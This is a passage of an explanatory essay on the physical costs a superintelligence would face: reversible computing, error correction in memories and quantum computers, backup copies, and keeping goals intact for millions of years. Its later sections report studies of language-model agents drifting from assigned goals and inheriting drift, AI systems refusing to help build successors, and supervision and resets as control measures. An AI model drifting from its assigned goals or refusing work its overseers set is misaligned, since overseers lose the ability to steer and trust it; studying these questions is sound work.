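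At the limits of physics, reversible steps use less energy when they run more slowly, while each erasure still takes at least kT ln 2 per random bit. In the pebble game, slowing down therefore raises λ and favours longer blocks. The four-state machine uses 0.53 of an erasure's energy per step when λ is 8. If an erasure takes the same energy at any speed, running at a tenth of the speed raises λ to 80 and lowers the figure to 0.28. However slowly the machine runs, it can't get below 0.25, because it still erases one saved state every four steps. More memory lowers that floor by allowing longer blocks, such as 1,024 steps with 12 saved states.

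An agent can make up for slow devices by using more of them. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the London company Vaire Computing, told the website FirstPrinciples that halving a chip's clock speed cuts its power to a quarter. Twice as many chips then do the same work for half the power. More generally, suppose there are N devices, each taking r steps a second and losing an energy cr per step, where c is a constant. Their total power is P = Ncr², so the number of steps they take each second is

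Nr = √(NP/c).

Quadrupling either the power or the hardware, while holding the other fixed, doubles the amount of computation. The 1.3×10⁴⁷ bits a second calculated earlier for a Dyson swarm therefore limits how fast the swarm can erase bits, not how fast it can compute. A superintelligence that wanted as much computation as possible would still have a use for more energy and for more matter to build hardware from.

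### Which goals can wait for slow answers

An AI that searches for prime numbers is well suited to running slowly because it can test each candidate on a separate device, needs almost no outside data, and loses nothing by finding a prime later unless it cares about getting them sooner. An AI that guards a painting has to recognise an intruder before the intruder reaches the painting, and its cameras keep supplying bits that it must store or erase. Controlling fast machinery and outmanoeuvring a rival also require quick answers.

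Extra hardware doesn't always remove the need for speed. If one percent of a job must be done one step at a time, adding devices of the same speed can't make the job more than a hundred times faster. To meet a tight deadline, those steps have to run fast and lose more energy. A deadline also makes uncomputation less attractive, since every extra move leaves less time for the others. In Thumann and Soloveichik's model, the friction of an erasure-free calculation with a fixed deadline grows as the square of the number of moves, so doubling the moves, as Bennett's original method does, quadruples the friction.

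Different parts of one system can run at different speeds. Thornton thinks adiabatic circuits suit highly repetitive work that keeps the hardware busy, and describes AI accelerators in which conventional logic handles control while adiabatic logic does the repetitive arithmetic. A superintelligence might similarly use fast, wasteful computers for urgent decisions and slow, efficient ones for everything else. How much of its work would be urgent depends on its goals and circumstances, which we can only guess, but the share would probably be larger while it still had serious rivals.

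### What engineers have measured

In August 2025 Vaire tested a chip called Ice River, which combines reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that recovers energy. The supply is a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth like a pendulum. The chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

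Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which retells a report in EE Times, gives more detailed figures. Vaire divided the power lost with a standard supply, which switches abruptly between two voltages, by the power lost with the resonator. This ratio, which Vaire calls the recovery factor, was 1.77 for a bank of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, a circuit that adds numbers. The capacitors therefore used 44% less energy with the resonator, and the adder used 29% less, which fits the figure in Science News. The chip handled data at 500 megahertz.

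Simulations had predicted a factor of 2, or a saving of half. The measured savings were smaller, but they show that the principle works in silicon made by an ordinary manufacturing process. They don't yet show that a reversible chip can beat a good commercial one. Before the test, Earley said in eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy* that most of the effort had gone into the resonator and that the logic was "relatively simple and unoptimized". A second chip was intended to be competitive in speed, power and size.

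A saving of 30% is tiny compared with the distance to the Landauer limit. A logic gate that uses a thousand times the limit would still use 700 times it.

DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen earlier programmes that made adiabatic test chips. Many of the chips performed as expected, but none of the programmes scaled them up enough for commercial use. DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, thinks the main obstacle is the inductor, the coil that stores energy while the power supply recycles it. About as much energy flows in and out of a reversible chip as a conventional chip would use, so a coil that loses even a small fraction of it on each cycle wastes a lot.

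As a remedy, DeBenedictis proposes a superconducting inductor that stores energy in the motion of its electrons instead of in a magnetic field. By his calculations, one layer of the material could supply a small chip that controls a quantum computer at 4 kelvin, but a leading AI accelerator would need hundreds of layers. He nevertheless told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it.

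### A gate that exists only in simulation

*Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence* (Loss, 2026) proposes storing each bit in the spin of a single particle, a magnetic property that can point up or down. Voltage pulses would make the particle hop between two spots on a chip, and its spin would flip only if the spins of two neighbours were both in a chosen state. For ordinary bits, this operation is a Toffoli gate. Other groups have demonstrated the hopping, but nobody has built this version of the gate.

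In his simulations, the gate produces the right outputs in 172 nanoseconds, with an error of up to about half a percent. A large machine would therefore need error correction, which reintroduces some erasure. He calculated the energy loss separately. Each gate operation takes 12 hops, and each hop loses about 4×10⁻²² joules in the insulating material around the electrodes, if the losses are as large as other researchers assumed for an existing device. The total is 4.8×10⁻²¹ joules, about 125 times the Landauer limit at 4 kelvin.

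Loss calculates that with smaller electrodes, better insulators and lower voltages, the gate could use between 0.1 and 0.7 times the limit. Going below the limit wouldn't break any law of physics, because the gate erases nothing. But by his own estimate, conditions at 4 kelvin favour a larger voltage, which gives a range of 0.25 to 1.6, so the gate might not get below the limit. He also assumes a power source that recovers the electrodes' energy on every cycle, and doing this efficiently was difficult in earlier reversible chips. Slowing this gate down wouldn't reduce its energy use, which in his model depends on the number of hops and their voltage, not on how long they take.

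Cooling adds far more, because a real refrigerator at 4 kelvin needs over 300 joules of work to remove one joule of heat. With the assumed losses, that brings each gate to about 1.6×10⁻¹⁸ joules, or 560 times the Landauer limit at room temperature. That is still about a hundredth of what Loss projects for the same gate built from the most efficient conventional transistors engineers are likely to achieve. A computer in deep space could instead radiate its heat to the sky without a refrigerator. At 4 kelvin, though, a square kilometre of radiating surface gets rid of only about 11 watts, enough for about 2×10²¹ of these gate operations a second.

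## What does it cost to keep errors out of a computation or a memory?

Bennett's method of running a calculation backwards works only if no accidental bit flips occur along the way. In a real machine, heat, radiation and faulty parts sometimes cause them. Fault tolerance means getting reliable results from unreliable parts through redundancy and repeated correction. The extra hardware can be modest, but even a reversible computer uses up negentropy on correction for as long as it runs.

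### Voting among copies

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, John von Neumann (1952) showed how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. His basic tool was a majority gate, which takes three copies of a bit and outputs the value that at least two of them have.

Suppose the output is the majority vote of three copies, each wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The output is wrong if exactly two copies are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three are, which has probability p³. The total is 3p² − 2p³, or about 3p² when p is small. If p is 1%, one vote reduces the error rate to about 0.03%. Voting again on three such results reduces it much further.

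| Layers of voting | Copies at the start | Chance that the final bit is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10⁻² |
| 1 | 3 | 3×10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 9 | 2.7×10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 27 | 2.1×10⁻¹³ |
| 4 | 81 | 1.4×10⁻²⁵ |

The table assumes that the majority gates never fail. If each gate gives the wrong output with probability ε, the error after a vote is

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³),

which can't be less than ε. With gates that fail once in a thousand operations, the error settles just above 0.1% however many layers there are. The benefit is that it stays there. A bit that passes through a thousand of these gates in a row without any voting has a 43% chance of being wrong at the end, so it is almost useless.

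Voting stops working if gates fail more than one time in six, because repeated votes then drive the error towards 50%, whatever it was at the start. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) extends this analysis to majority gates with more inputs. For five inputs, the limit is 7/30, or about 23%. A whole computer needs much more reliable gates, because many of them combine different signals instead of comparing copies, and their errors add up. Von Neumann's first construction for arbitrary circuits requires gates that fail less than 0.73% of the time.

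That construction roughly triples the number of parts for every step in the longest chain of operations. A calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2×10⁷⁶ times as many gates, far too many to build. He proposed instead to replace each wire with a bundle of N wires. A bundle counts as "yes" if at least 93% of its wires are on, and as "no" if at most 7% are. After every operation, extra gates compare wires picked at random from the bundle and bring the wires closer to agreement.

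With gates that fail 0.5% of the time, an operation on bundles of 1,000 wires fails about 3% of the time. With 10,000 wires it fails about three times in ten billion, and with 20,000 about once in 10¹⁸. These failure rates are a later editor's recalculated values, slightly higher than those in the lectures. Von Neumann considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting every five microseconds. To make no more than one error in eight hours, it would need bundles of about 14,000 wires. A quarter more wires would make errors 1,600 times rarer.

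Errors become exponentially rarer as the bundles grow, so the redundancy needed rises only with the logarithm of the number of operations. In this example, adding roughly 10,000 wires to each bundle would let a machine run a billion times as long between errors.

More accurate parts, where they are available, can use less energy than extra copies. With the devices that Riechers and colleagues studied, three copies with an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ each and an error-free majority vote would lower the error rate to 3×10⁻³⁰ and release at least 104 kT of heat. A single device with an error rate of 3×10⁻³⁰ could release as little as 68 kT.

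### Why errors rule out free computing

A majority gate reduces three copies of a bit to one, so it loses information. A designer can make it reversible by adding two outputs, one for whether the first and second copies disagree and one for whether the first and third do. The three outputs determine the three original bits, but they also leave the machine with a record of where the error was. Running the gate backwards would clear the record but restore the error. The machine therefore has to erase the record or keep supplying blank bits for new records. If 1% of copies are wrong, the errors in each group of three carry about 0.24 bits of entropy on average, and correcting them uses up about that much negentropy.

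*Limitations of Noisy Reversible Computation* (Aharonov, Ben-Or and colleagues, 1996) proves a result about reversible machines that get no fresh blank bits. In its model, all the bits are present at the start, the gates never fail, and noise flips each bit with probability p at every time step. The proof tracks the machine's information I, defined as the number of bits minus their entropy in bits.

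1. A machine with n bits in a known state starts with I = n.
2. A reversible gate only rearranges the possible states, so it leaves I unchanged.
3. Each round of noise multiplies I by at most (1 − 2p)².
4. After t steps, I is at most (1 − 2p)²ᵗ × n. Once this is far below one bit, reading any output is little better than tossing a coin.

If p is one in a thousand, the information halves about every 173 steps. A machine with a trillion bits has less than one bit of information left after about 6,900 steps, and doubling its size adds only about 173 more. To have one bit left after a million steps, a machine would have to start with about 10¹⁷³⁹ bits, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

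The size of such a machine therefore has to grow exponentially with the depth of the calculation (the number of steps that must be done one after another). Aharonov and colleagues also show that exponential size is enough if p is small. The machine starts with 3ᵗ copies of every bit and uses up two-thirds of the remaining copies in each round of votes.

The limit disappears if the machine can bring in blank bits while it runs. Each blank bit supplies one bit of negentropy, and once the initial supply runs out or decays, the machine can get another only by erasing a used one. The amounts can be small. A bit that flips with probability 0.001 per step gains about 0.011 bits of entropy per step, so correcting the errors in a million bits over a million steps takes about 1.1×10¹⁰ bits of negentropy, or 3×10⁻¹¹ joules at 300 kelvin. Unlike the energy lost to friction, the energy used for correction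 doesn't fall when the machine runs more slowly. If noise strikes at a fixed rate per second, a slower calculation gives it more time to cause errors.

The theorem also depends on the kind of noise. In *Quantum Refrigerator*, Ben Or, Gottesman and Hassidim (2013) asked how long a quantum computer could run without fresh qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. If noise scrambles the qubits completely, the running time grows only with the logarithm of the number of qubits. If noise destroys the combinations but leaves 0s and 1s unchanged, the machine can set blank qubits aside at the start, and the running time grows as a power of the number of qubits.

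The running time can grow exponentially if the noise pulls every qubit towards one state, such as 0. The machine then stores its used qubits until the noise has nearly reset them, and moves the remaining disorder into some of them so that others come out clean. *Complexity of Local Quantum Circuits under Nonunital Noise* (2024) uses the same idea in circuits that have only local connections. Noise that resets qubits carries their entropy into the surroundings as heat, and under the second law the machine's controls have to keep supplying that energy.

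### The least power that an actively repaired memory needs

Errors also build up in data that a machine is only storing. Gács (1986) says that information held anywhere during a computation decays, so the machine has to maintain it actively. Von Neumann thought that error should have a thermodynamic theory and admitted that his own treatment fell far short of one. *Thermodynamic limits of information storage under persistent noise* (Tanabe, 2026) supplies part of that theory.

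Tanabe's memory has M physical bits. Noise flips each bit in either direction at an average rate λ, and a repair mechanism can flip a given bit at a rate of at most r. The ratio ρ = r/λ compares the maximum repair rate with the noise rate.

Suppose that repair always works at full speed. Correct bits go wrong at the rate λ, while wrong bits become correct at the rate λ + r, because noise occasionally fixes an error by chance. The two flows balance when the share of wrong bits is

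q* = 1/(2 + ρ).

The memory's capacity, which is the largest number of stored bits per physical bit, is then

R* = 1 − h(q*),

where h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). With a ratio of 10, one bit in twelve is wrong at any moment and the capacity is 0.59. With a ratio of 100, one in 102 is wrong and the capacity is 0.92. Tanabe proves that no code or repair strategy can do better unless it has a separate copy of the data to consult.

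For any density R below the capacity, the least power that the memory needs at temperature T is

P = kTλM × (1 − 2q) ln[ρ(1 − q) / ((ρ + 2)q − 1)],

where q is the solution of h(q) = 1 − R that lies below one-half. This q is the share of wrong bits that an ideal code of that density can tolerate. The factor 1 − 2q is the net number of errors per bit that repair has to undo in the average time between flips. The logarithm is the entropy, in units of k, that goes with undoing each of them. It is larger the more rarely the repair mechanism runs in reverse and creates an error.

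At a density of 0.5, where two physical bits store one bit of data, q is about 11%. The factor multiplying kTλM is then 2.59 for a ratio of 10 and 1.69 for a ratio of 100, and infinitely fast repair would lower it only to 1.63. At this density and a ratio of 100, each stored bit needs at least 3.38 kT of energy in the average time between flips. Using more physical bits can reduce this minimum, but never below 2.80 kT.

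The minimum power grows without limit close to the capacity, because the repair mechanism has to run at full speed and almost never in reverse, and a process that never runs in reverse produces infinite entropy. But the growth is slow. With a ratio of 100, getting ten times closer to the capacity adds about 2.3 to the factor of 1.69.

Storing data for a long time doesn't take much more power than the minimum. Tanabe considers about a million physical bits, at half density and a ratio of 100, that have to last a million times the average time between flips of one bit. If the bits are divided into 128 blocks, 27% more power than the minimum is enough to keep the chance of losing anything to about one in ten million. With eight larger blocks, the excess is 8%. These results prove that suitable codes exist but don't provide designs for them. Very small codes do much worse. In simulations of a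 40-bit code, a single reading succeeded 99.9% of the time, but the memory had only a 69% chance of keeping its contents for the average time between flips of one bit.

### Storing 10⁴⁰ bits

Suppose that a superintelligence has a memory of 10⁴⁰ physical bits at 3 kelvin. At one silicon atom per bit, this would have the mass of a small asteroid. Suppose also that noise flips each bit once a year, that repair can work a hundred times as fast, and that the density is 0.5. The least power is

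P = 4.14×10⁻²³ J × 3.17×10⁻⁸ per second × 10⁴⁰ × 1.69 ≈ 2.2×10¹⁰ watts.

This is 22 gigawatts, a little over a thousandth of humanity's energy supply and about one part in 17 quadrillion of the Sun's output. Getting rid of the heat would be harder than supplying the power. A surface at 3 kelvin radiates only slightly more than it absorbs from the 2.7-kelvin sky, so the memory would need radiators with about 30 times Earth's surface area.

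The power needed is proportional to the flip rate, which is assumed here. If each bit flipped once a second, the memory would need 7×10¹⁷ watts, about four times the power of the sunlight that reaches Earth. If each bit flipped a billion times a second, it would need nearly twice the Sun's whole output. An agent that wants a very large memory therefore has a strong reason to build hardware whose bits rarely flip.

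The 22 gigawatts also exclude the energy used by the decoder, which identifies the wrong bits. Tanabe's repair mechanism responds to the state of a whole block at once, and the calculation doesn't count the energy this takes. Abeywardena and Draper (2026), in *Thermodynamic characterization of message-passing*, have started to calculate how much entropy a decoder must produce. They study a code that protects four bits with three extra ones. Even for this code, the decoder's main program has more than 4.2 million states. They find that identical decoding steps can produce different amounts of entropy, depending on how well the hardware suits its inputs. Their method doesn't yet extend to large codes and leaves out the energy for copying data to and from memory, so it is still unknown how much a decoder would add to the 22 gigawatts.

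Maintenance also limits how much energy a machine can save by computing slowly. Slower steps lose less energy to friction, but the memory needs upkeep for longer. Tanabe considers a calculation of D steps on a machine that can take at most r_c steps a second, while its memory produces entropy at a rate B, in units of k. A lower bound on the total entropy is smallest when the calculation lasts

τ = (D/r_c) × √(1 + 2r_c/B).

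If the memory produces half a unit of entropy in the time of the fastest possible step, the best duration is about 2.2 times the minimum, rising to 141 times the minimum if it produces a ten-thousandth of a unit. The AI that searches for prime numbers could therefore work very slowly only if its memory needed little repair. It could also reduce B by discarding or passively storing whatever it didn't currently need.

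### Passive memories

A passive memory relies on an energy barrier between 0 and 1, like the barrier between the two resting places in the Lyon experiment. Heat makes the bit jump a barrier of height E at an average rate of

f e^(−E/kT),

where f is the number of attempts per second. *Towards Gigayear Storage Using a Silicon-Nitride/Tungsten Based Medium* (2013) assumes a billion attempts a second and accepts the loss of one bit in 100,000. Data then lasts a million years with a barrier of 63 kT, and a billion years with 70 kT. By the same formula, 50 kT would be enough for less than two years and 40 kT for about forty minutes.

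Passive storage works extremely well at low temperatures. A barrier of 70 kT at 300 kelvin is 7,000 kT at 3 kelvin, so heat would practically never flip the bit. Most errors would then come from radiation and quantum tunnelling, which this formula ignores. Tanabe's minimum doesn't apply to passive memories, because it assumes that no barrier can suppress the noise. A memory of that size would therefore need the 22 gigawatts only if barriers couldn't prevent its errors.

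Many weak parts can together form a high energy barrier against errors. In a square grid of tiny magnets, L on each side, each magnet tends to point the same way as its neighbours, so the grid can store a 1 as all up and a 0 as all down. To change one into the other, heat has to push a boundary between "up" and "down" right across the grid, and the energy of that boundary grows with L. *Feasibility of self-correcting quantum memory and thermal stability of topological order* (2011) estimates that the storage time grows exponentially with L if the grid is cold enough, although the law behind this estimate is empirical and hard to verify. The magnets around an accidental flip tend to turn it back, as a majority gate would, but without a decoder or a power supply. Making a single line of magnets longer doesn't help, because the boundary is a single point whose energy doesn't depend on the line's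 length.

A barrier only delays the loss of data. Chiuchiù and López-Suárez (2017) explain in *Cost of remembering a bit of information* that a stored bit's chance of being wrong rises towards one-half unless the bit is refreshed periodically.

High barriers can also make rewriting harder. *Shortcuts to Thermodynamic Computing* (2018) analyses erasures that take a fixed time and finds that the extra work grows almost in proportion to how long the memory holds its data, so a memory that lasts a thousand times longer would take about a thousand times as much extra work to erase. Better control could probably avoid much of this work, since the Lyon group lowered the barrier before moving the bead. Still, passive storage best suits data that rarely changes. A superintelligence might use it for archives and use active repair for working memory, which changes too often for high barriers to be practical.

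### Quantum error correction

Quantum computers can do some calculations much faster than ordinary ones, but they can't correct errors by taking a majority vote among copies, because an unknown qubit can't be copied and reading one usually disturbs it. A quantum code instead spreads the contents of one qubit over several. The machine repeatedly checks certain relations between them without reading any qubit individually. The results of these checks, called the syndrome, indicate which error has probably occurred.

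The machine has to record each syndrome and eventually erase it. Czartowski and Binder (2026), in *Energetic Costs of Subspace Quantum Error Correction*, calculate the minimum energy for this. One of their examples is a code that uses five qubits to protect one. If each of the three basic kinds of error strikes each qubit with probability p per round, and p is small, erasing the record takes at least about

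15p(1 − ln p) × kT.

For p = 0.001 this is 0.12 kT per round, about a sixth of the Landauer limit for erasing one random bit. The figure is low because most rounds find no error, so the record contains little information.

That minimum assumes that the machine first reduces the four check results to a label for the error. If it stores them as separate bits and erases them one by one, the minimum rises to 0.19 kT. Codes produce less entropy when their checks involve fewer qubits or when several errors have the same remedy. A 25-by-25 patch of the widely used surface code, which arranges qubits in a grid, needs about 28 kT per round if the machine erases every result separately.

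Czartowski and Binder leave out the energy for gates, cooling and decoding, which in practice is far larger. *The Threshold Theorem in Watts* (Hagar, 2026) cites a working paper by the research organisation RAND that extrapolates from existing refrigerators and estimates about 6.25 watts per physical qubit. At that rate, a machine breaking one 2,048-bit RSA encryption key would draw about 125 megawatts and use 890 megawatt-hours. The 25-by-25 patch has 1,249 qubits, including those that perform the checks, and would draw about 7,800 watts. At a million rounds a second, erasing its syndromes at 300 kelvin would require only about 10⁻¹³ watts of that.

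Researchers still dispute whether large quantum computers can keep this overhead under control. According to the threshold theorem, if the error rate is below a critical value, a quantum computer can run for as long as required with hardware that grows only slowly. Hagar objects that the original proofs did not account for recalibrating the machine, decoding in time or supplying cold qubits, and that nobody has measured how total power rises as errors become rarer. On Google's Willow processor, the decoder took 63 microseconds on average to respond, while a new round of checks began every 1.1 microseconds. In a separate 15-hour test, the team had to recalibrate three times, but error correction worked about equally well throughout.

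The physicist Robert Alicki and colleagues made the more fundamental objection that the laws of thermodynamics may not allow fast gates, a constant supply of cold qubits and noise without memory all at once. *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* (2026) reports that this objection failed to convince most of the field and that there are substantial counterarguments. If Alicki is right, a superintelligence might have to do without large quantum computers, but it could still protect ordinary bits with von Neumann's methods.

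## What does it cost to keep machines and goals intact for millions of years?

Error correction protects data only while the hardware that stores it keeps working. Hardware wears out, radiation and dust damage it, and fires sometimes destroy it. A system with a steady supply of energy and material can keep replacing its parts. Keeping it working towards the same goal is harder, and more energy helps with only part of that problem.

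### Replacing worn parts

Radiation damages solid matter slowly. In *Benchmarking inscribed matter probes*, a study of small probes that would carry data between stars, Hippke, Leyland and Learned (2017) estimate that cosmic rays cause about 100 million collisions a year in each cubic centimetre, and that each collision knocks fewer than a thousand atoms out of place. At that rate, fewer than one atom in a million would move in a million years. Ten centimetres of polyethylene stops only about 30% of the particles, so shielding is heavy, and they prefer to use the mass for error-correcting codes.

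Running machines fail much sooner than inert records. Baker, Shah and colleagues, in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, put the typical lifetime of computing hardware at five years. If a system has mass M, takes energy e per kilogram to remake and lasts for an average time τ, its replacement power is

P = Me/τ.

Suppose each square metre of a Dyson swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun weighs one kilogram, turns a fifth of the sunlight into electricity, and takes 100 million joules to remake, about twice the electricity needed to smelt a kilogram of aluminium. It would generate that much energy in about four days. If it lasted 30 years, replacement would use 0.04% of its output. If the hardware took a hundred times as much energy to remake and lasted only five years, replacement would use 23%. These inputs are guesses, but they show that durability could matter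 a lot for a swarm made mostly of computer chips.

The swarm also needs steering to prevent collisions. *Ground to Dust* (Lacki 2025) calculates that a full swarm at Earth's distance would destroy itself within about a year if its orbits became random, and possibly within days once fragments started hitting other collectors. Orderly orbits would last longer, but the gravity of planets gradually makes them cross. *Dust to Dust* (Lacki 2026) gives one such disturbance, from a planet like Jupiter, a full cycle of about 150,000 years.

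Collectors can steer without fuel by reflecting sunlight. Even a heavy collector, at a tonne per square metre, could change its speed by about 140 metres a second in a thousand years. Correcting an orbital eccentricity of 0.01 takes a change of about 300 metres a second, and the disturbances take tens of thousands of years to develop. The builder could instead remove the planets, and Lacki estimates that dismantling Earth would take a few days of the Sun's output. But if sunlight is enough for steering, stability alone is a weak reason to remove them.

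Recycling wouldn't be perfect either. Sunlight blows the finest dust out of the system, so the swarm would occasionally need new material from asteroids or other bodies. (An early AI would depend on human industry for its spare parts.)

### How many copies are enough?

If a site burns down, its data can be recovered only from a copy stored elsewhere. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, found that for something to have a chance of lasting forever, the number of copies needs to grow only with the logarithm of time.

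1. Each copy fails in a given year with probability μ, independently of the others, and the survivors replace it before the next year.
2. If there are N copies, they all fail in the same year with probability μᴺ. The chance of surviving every year is therefore the product of 1 − μ^N(t) over all years t.
3. If N never changes, every factor is the same number below one, so the product shrinks to zero.
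4. If N grows, the product stays above zero as long as the yearly risks, μ^N(t), add up to a finite total.
5. Let N(t) be the logarithm of t to base a. The yearly risk is then t^(−s), where s = ln(1/μ)/ln a. The total is finite if s is greater than one, which means that a has to be less than 1/μ.

This formula gives zero copies in year 1, so a practical plan has to start with a few extra. If each copy has a 10% chance of failing each year, and the plan keeps 3 + 2 log₁₀ t copies in year t, rounded up, the risk of losing them all that year is at most 0.001/t². These risks add up to at most about 0.0016 over all years, so the chance of surviving forever is at least 99.8%. The plan needs 3 copies in the first year, 15 after a million years and 21 after a billion, and by then about two copies would need replacing each year.

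Adding copies half as fast, with 3 + log₁₀ t copies at time t, would not be enough for permanent survival, because the total risk would keep growing. But the risk would grow so slowly that the chance of lasting a trillion years would still be about 99%. Permanent survival is an idealisation in any case because, as Sandberg and Armstrong acknowledge, matter may eventually become too unstable to store anything.

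### Copies that nobody checks

The calculation assumes that somebody notices a lost copy within the year. In *Selecting efficient and reliable preservation strategies*, Altman and Landau (2019) ran hundreds of thousands of simulations of digital library collections, with disk errors, local faults such as broken air conditioning, failures of whole storage companies, and shocks that hit several companies at once. Without regular checking and repair, no reasonable number of copies prevented significant losses over long periods, and five unchecked copies did worse than three checked once a year.

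Regular repair can protect a document better than extra copies do. Suppose that each copy independently has a 1% chance per year of becoming unreadable. With five unchecked copies, the chance that all are unreadable is 10% after a century and 97% after five centuries. With three copies that someone checks and repairs every year, the document is lost only if all three fail in the same year, and the chance of that happening within five centuries is about 0.05%.

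Many faults also go unnoticed when they occur. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that silent errors in blocks of data are five times as common as failures of whole disks. If an archive checks for damage only when someone requests a file, every copy may already be lost.

In the simulations, five copies checked yearly survived for over a century across the whole plausible range of disk quality. But if the storage companies could fail, this plan worked only when the companies had half-lives of at least eight to ten years. A superintelligence would also need to find damage before it accumulates, because that follows from the arithmetic, but the specific figures describe human institutions and don't carry over.

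### Disasters that hit every copy

Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. Baker and colleagues describe a New York data centre destroyed in the attacks of 11 September 2001. Operations switched to a backup site across the river, but chaos in the streets kept staff from reaching it, and eventually the site could no longer run unattended.

Altman and Landau simulated frequent shocks that each destroyed three storage services at once. Even nine copies checked monthly could not reliably protect a collection, but eight copies checked weekly might. Protecting against deliberate attacks requires further redundancy. If an enemy can take over s of the computers that do the checking, the system needs at least 3s + 1 of them to reach reliable decisions, so it needs seven computers to withstand the loss of two.

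Partial dependence between copies only raises the number needed. Sandberg and Armstrong show that if a fraction r of the copies always survive or fail together, (N − 1)/(1 − r) copies are as safe as N independent ones. A risk that can destroy every copy at once is much worse. Eubanks (2008) shows in *Survival Strategies* that any constant risk of this kind, however small, eventually reduces the chance of survival to zero.

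The table continues the earlier example. Its last column adds a one-in-a-million chance each year of a disaster that destroys everything.

| Time | Independent copies needed | Copies needed if half share one fate | Highest possible chance of survival with the common risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 9 | 16 | 99.9% |
| 1 million years | 15 | 28 | 37% |
| 1 billion years | 21 | 40 | Practically zero |

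Adding copies can't improve the last column. For a 99% chance of lasting a million years, the common risk has to stay below about one in 100 million per year. The software that detects and replaces lost copies can be a common risk too, since one fault in it could affect every copy. Sandberg and Armstrong suggest running several independent replacement systems and slowly adding more, but they expect common risks to dominate in practice.

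### Could a goal last for trillions of years?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman apply these methods to goals in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI. They argue that AI could make it possible to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen goal for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. Their three-part argument assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

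- The institution can preserve a detailed record of its goal. The record could include whole digital minds, which could judge cases that no written rule anticipated.
- It can staff itself with AI systems that keep following that goal.
- If it starts with uncontested military and economic power, it can prevent disasters and rivals from ending it.

Forethought links to a worked example of storing a petabyte (10¹⁵ bytes) for a billion years. Each bit has a 1.5×10⁻¹¹ chance per day of flipping, which is typical of ordinary computer memory. Once a day, the system resets all copies of each bit to the majority value.

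With only one copy, a bit has a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years without flipping. With three copies, about two million of the petabyte's eight quadrillion bits would still go wrong. With five, the chance that every bit survives is about 99.99%. To guard against accidents, five sites in the example each keep all five copies, which takes 25 petabytes in total. If each site has a 0.1% chance per day of losing its data, the others restore it within a day, and the sites fail independently, the chance that at least one site always has the data is 99.96%.

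Correcting the flipped bits takes almost no energy in principle. At 300 kelvin, the minimum for all 25 petabytes is about 0.12 joules over the billion years. In practice, the data would fill about a thousand large hard drives drawing several kilowatts in total. Replacing them every five years without recycling would use about 140 million tonnes of material in a billion years, the mass of an asteroid less than 500 metres across. This would also require a working civilisation to supply the electricity and the new drives. Still, storing the goal would use a trivial share of the resources of anything that controlled a star.

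Forethought also cites an estimate that natural disasters have about a one-in-10,000 chance of destroying humanity or permanently ending civilisation this century, or one in a million per year, the same as the common risk in the table. The report argues that an AI civilisation would face much less danger. Asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes threaten humanity mainly through dust that blocks sunlight and kills crops, and machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared.

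The paper describes the storage and defence parts of its argument as solid but expresses less certainty that AI systems would keep following the goal. It is most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could achieve that by stagnating. It also rates a society stable for a trillion years as more likely than not to be possible, unless aliens intervene. The paper claims that a dominant institution could achieve this after solving the problem of giving AI systems the intended goals, but does not forecast that one will.

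### A perfect record can still lead to different behaviour

Error correction ensures that a machine stores its data and runs its programs correctly. As Forethought points out, it can't prevent changes that result from correct processing, such as learning something new. Suppose an AI guarding a painting has a flawless copy of its instructions, but after a million years of restoration none of the original paint is left. Whether the restored object is still "the painting" depends on what the instructions meant, which the AI can't determine by checking that its copy is accurate.

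The institution could restart an original copy of the mind that stores its goal and ask for a ruling. It could also give several such copies the same facts in different orders and see whether they agree. This takes computing power, but only for difficult cases. If the copies keep disagreeing, a very cautious institution could avoid the question, or even halt progress in philosophy and technology so that fewer new questions arise. The main loss would then be knowledge, but the institution could also be in physical danger if it never developed the technology to leave Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable.

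Present AI systems can drift from their goals even when their stored parameters stay the same. Arike and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025) found that all the language-model agents it tested drifted more from their assigned goals when long tasks required them to adapt and something in the environment pushed them towards another goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent agents resisted such pressure much better, mostly keeping to the goal of maximising a fictional hedge fund's profits. But they often drifted when they took over from weaker agents that had already drifted and whose past actions they could see. These experiments are weak evidence about a superintelligence designed for stability, but they show that one system can pass drift on to another.

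Replacing a system with a better one creates a similar risk. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses AI systems that refuse to help build a successor unless the successor has the same guarantees. It concludes that making behaviour persist through many generations would presumably be even harder than steering one system. If each generation has a 99.9% chance of passing the goal on intact, the goal has a 37% chance of surviving a thousand generations.

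Majority votes remove random drift, but not a flaw that every copy shares. Eubanks connects the problem of self-modification to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Proofs about particular programs are still possible, so a cautious AI could limit itself to successors that it can verify, though this might make it less capable.

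Forethought proposes resetting AI systems often and having others supervise them, both of which use energy. If every working system had a supervisor of the same size, supervision would use half of all computing power, a far bigger share than storing the goal. But more supervision doesn't help if the supervisors can't recognise when a system's goals have drifted, and their ability to do that depends on how well they understand the systems they are checking.

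### Staying coordinated across light-years

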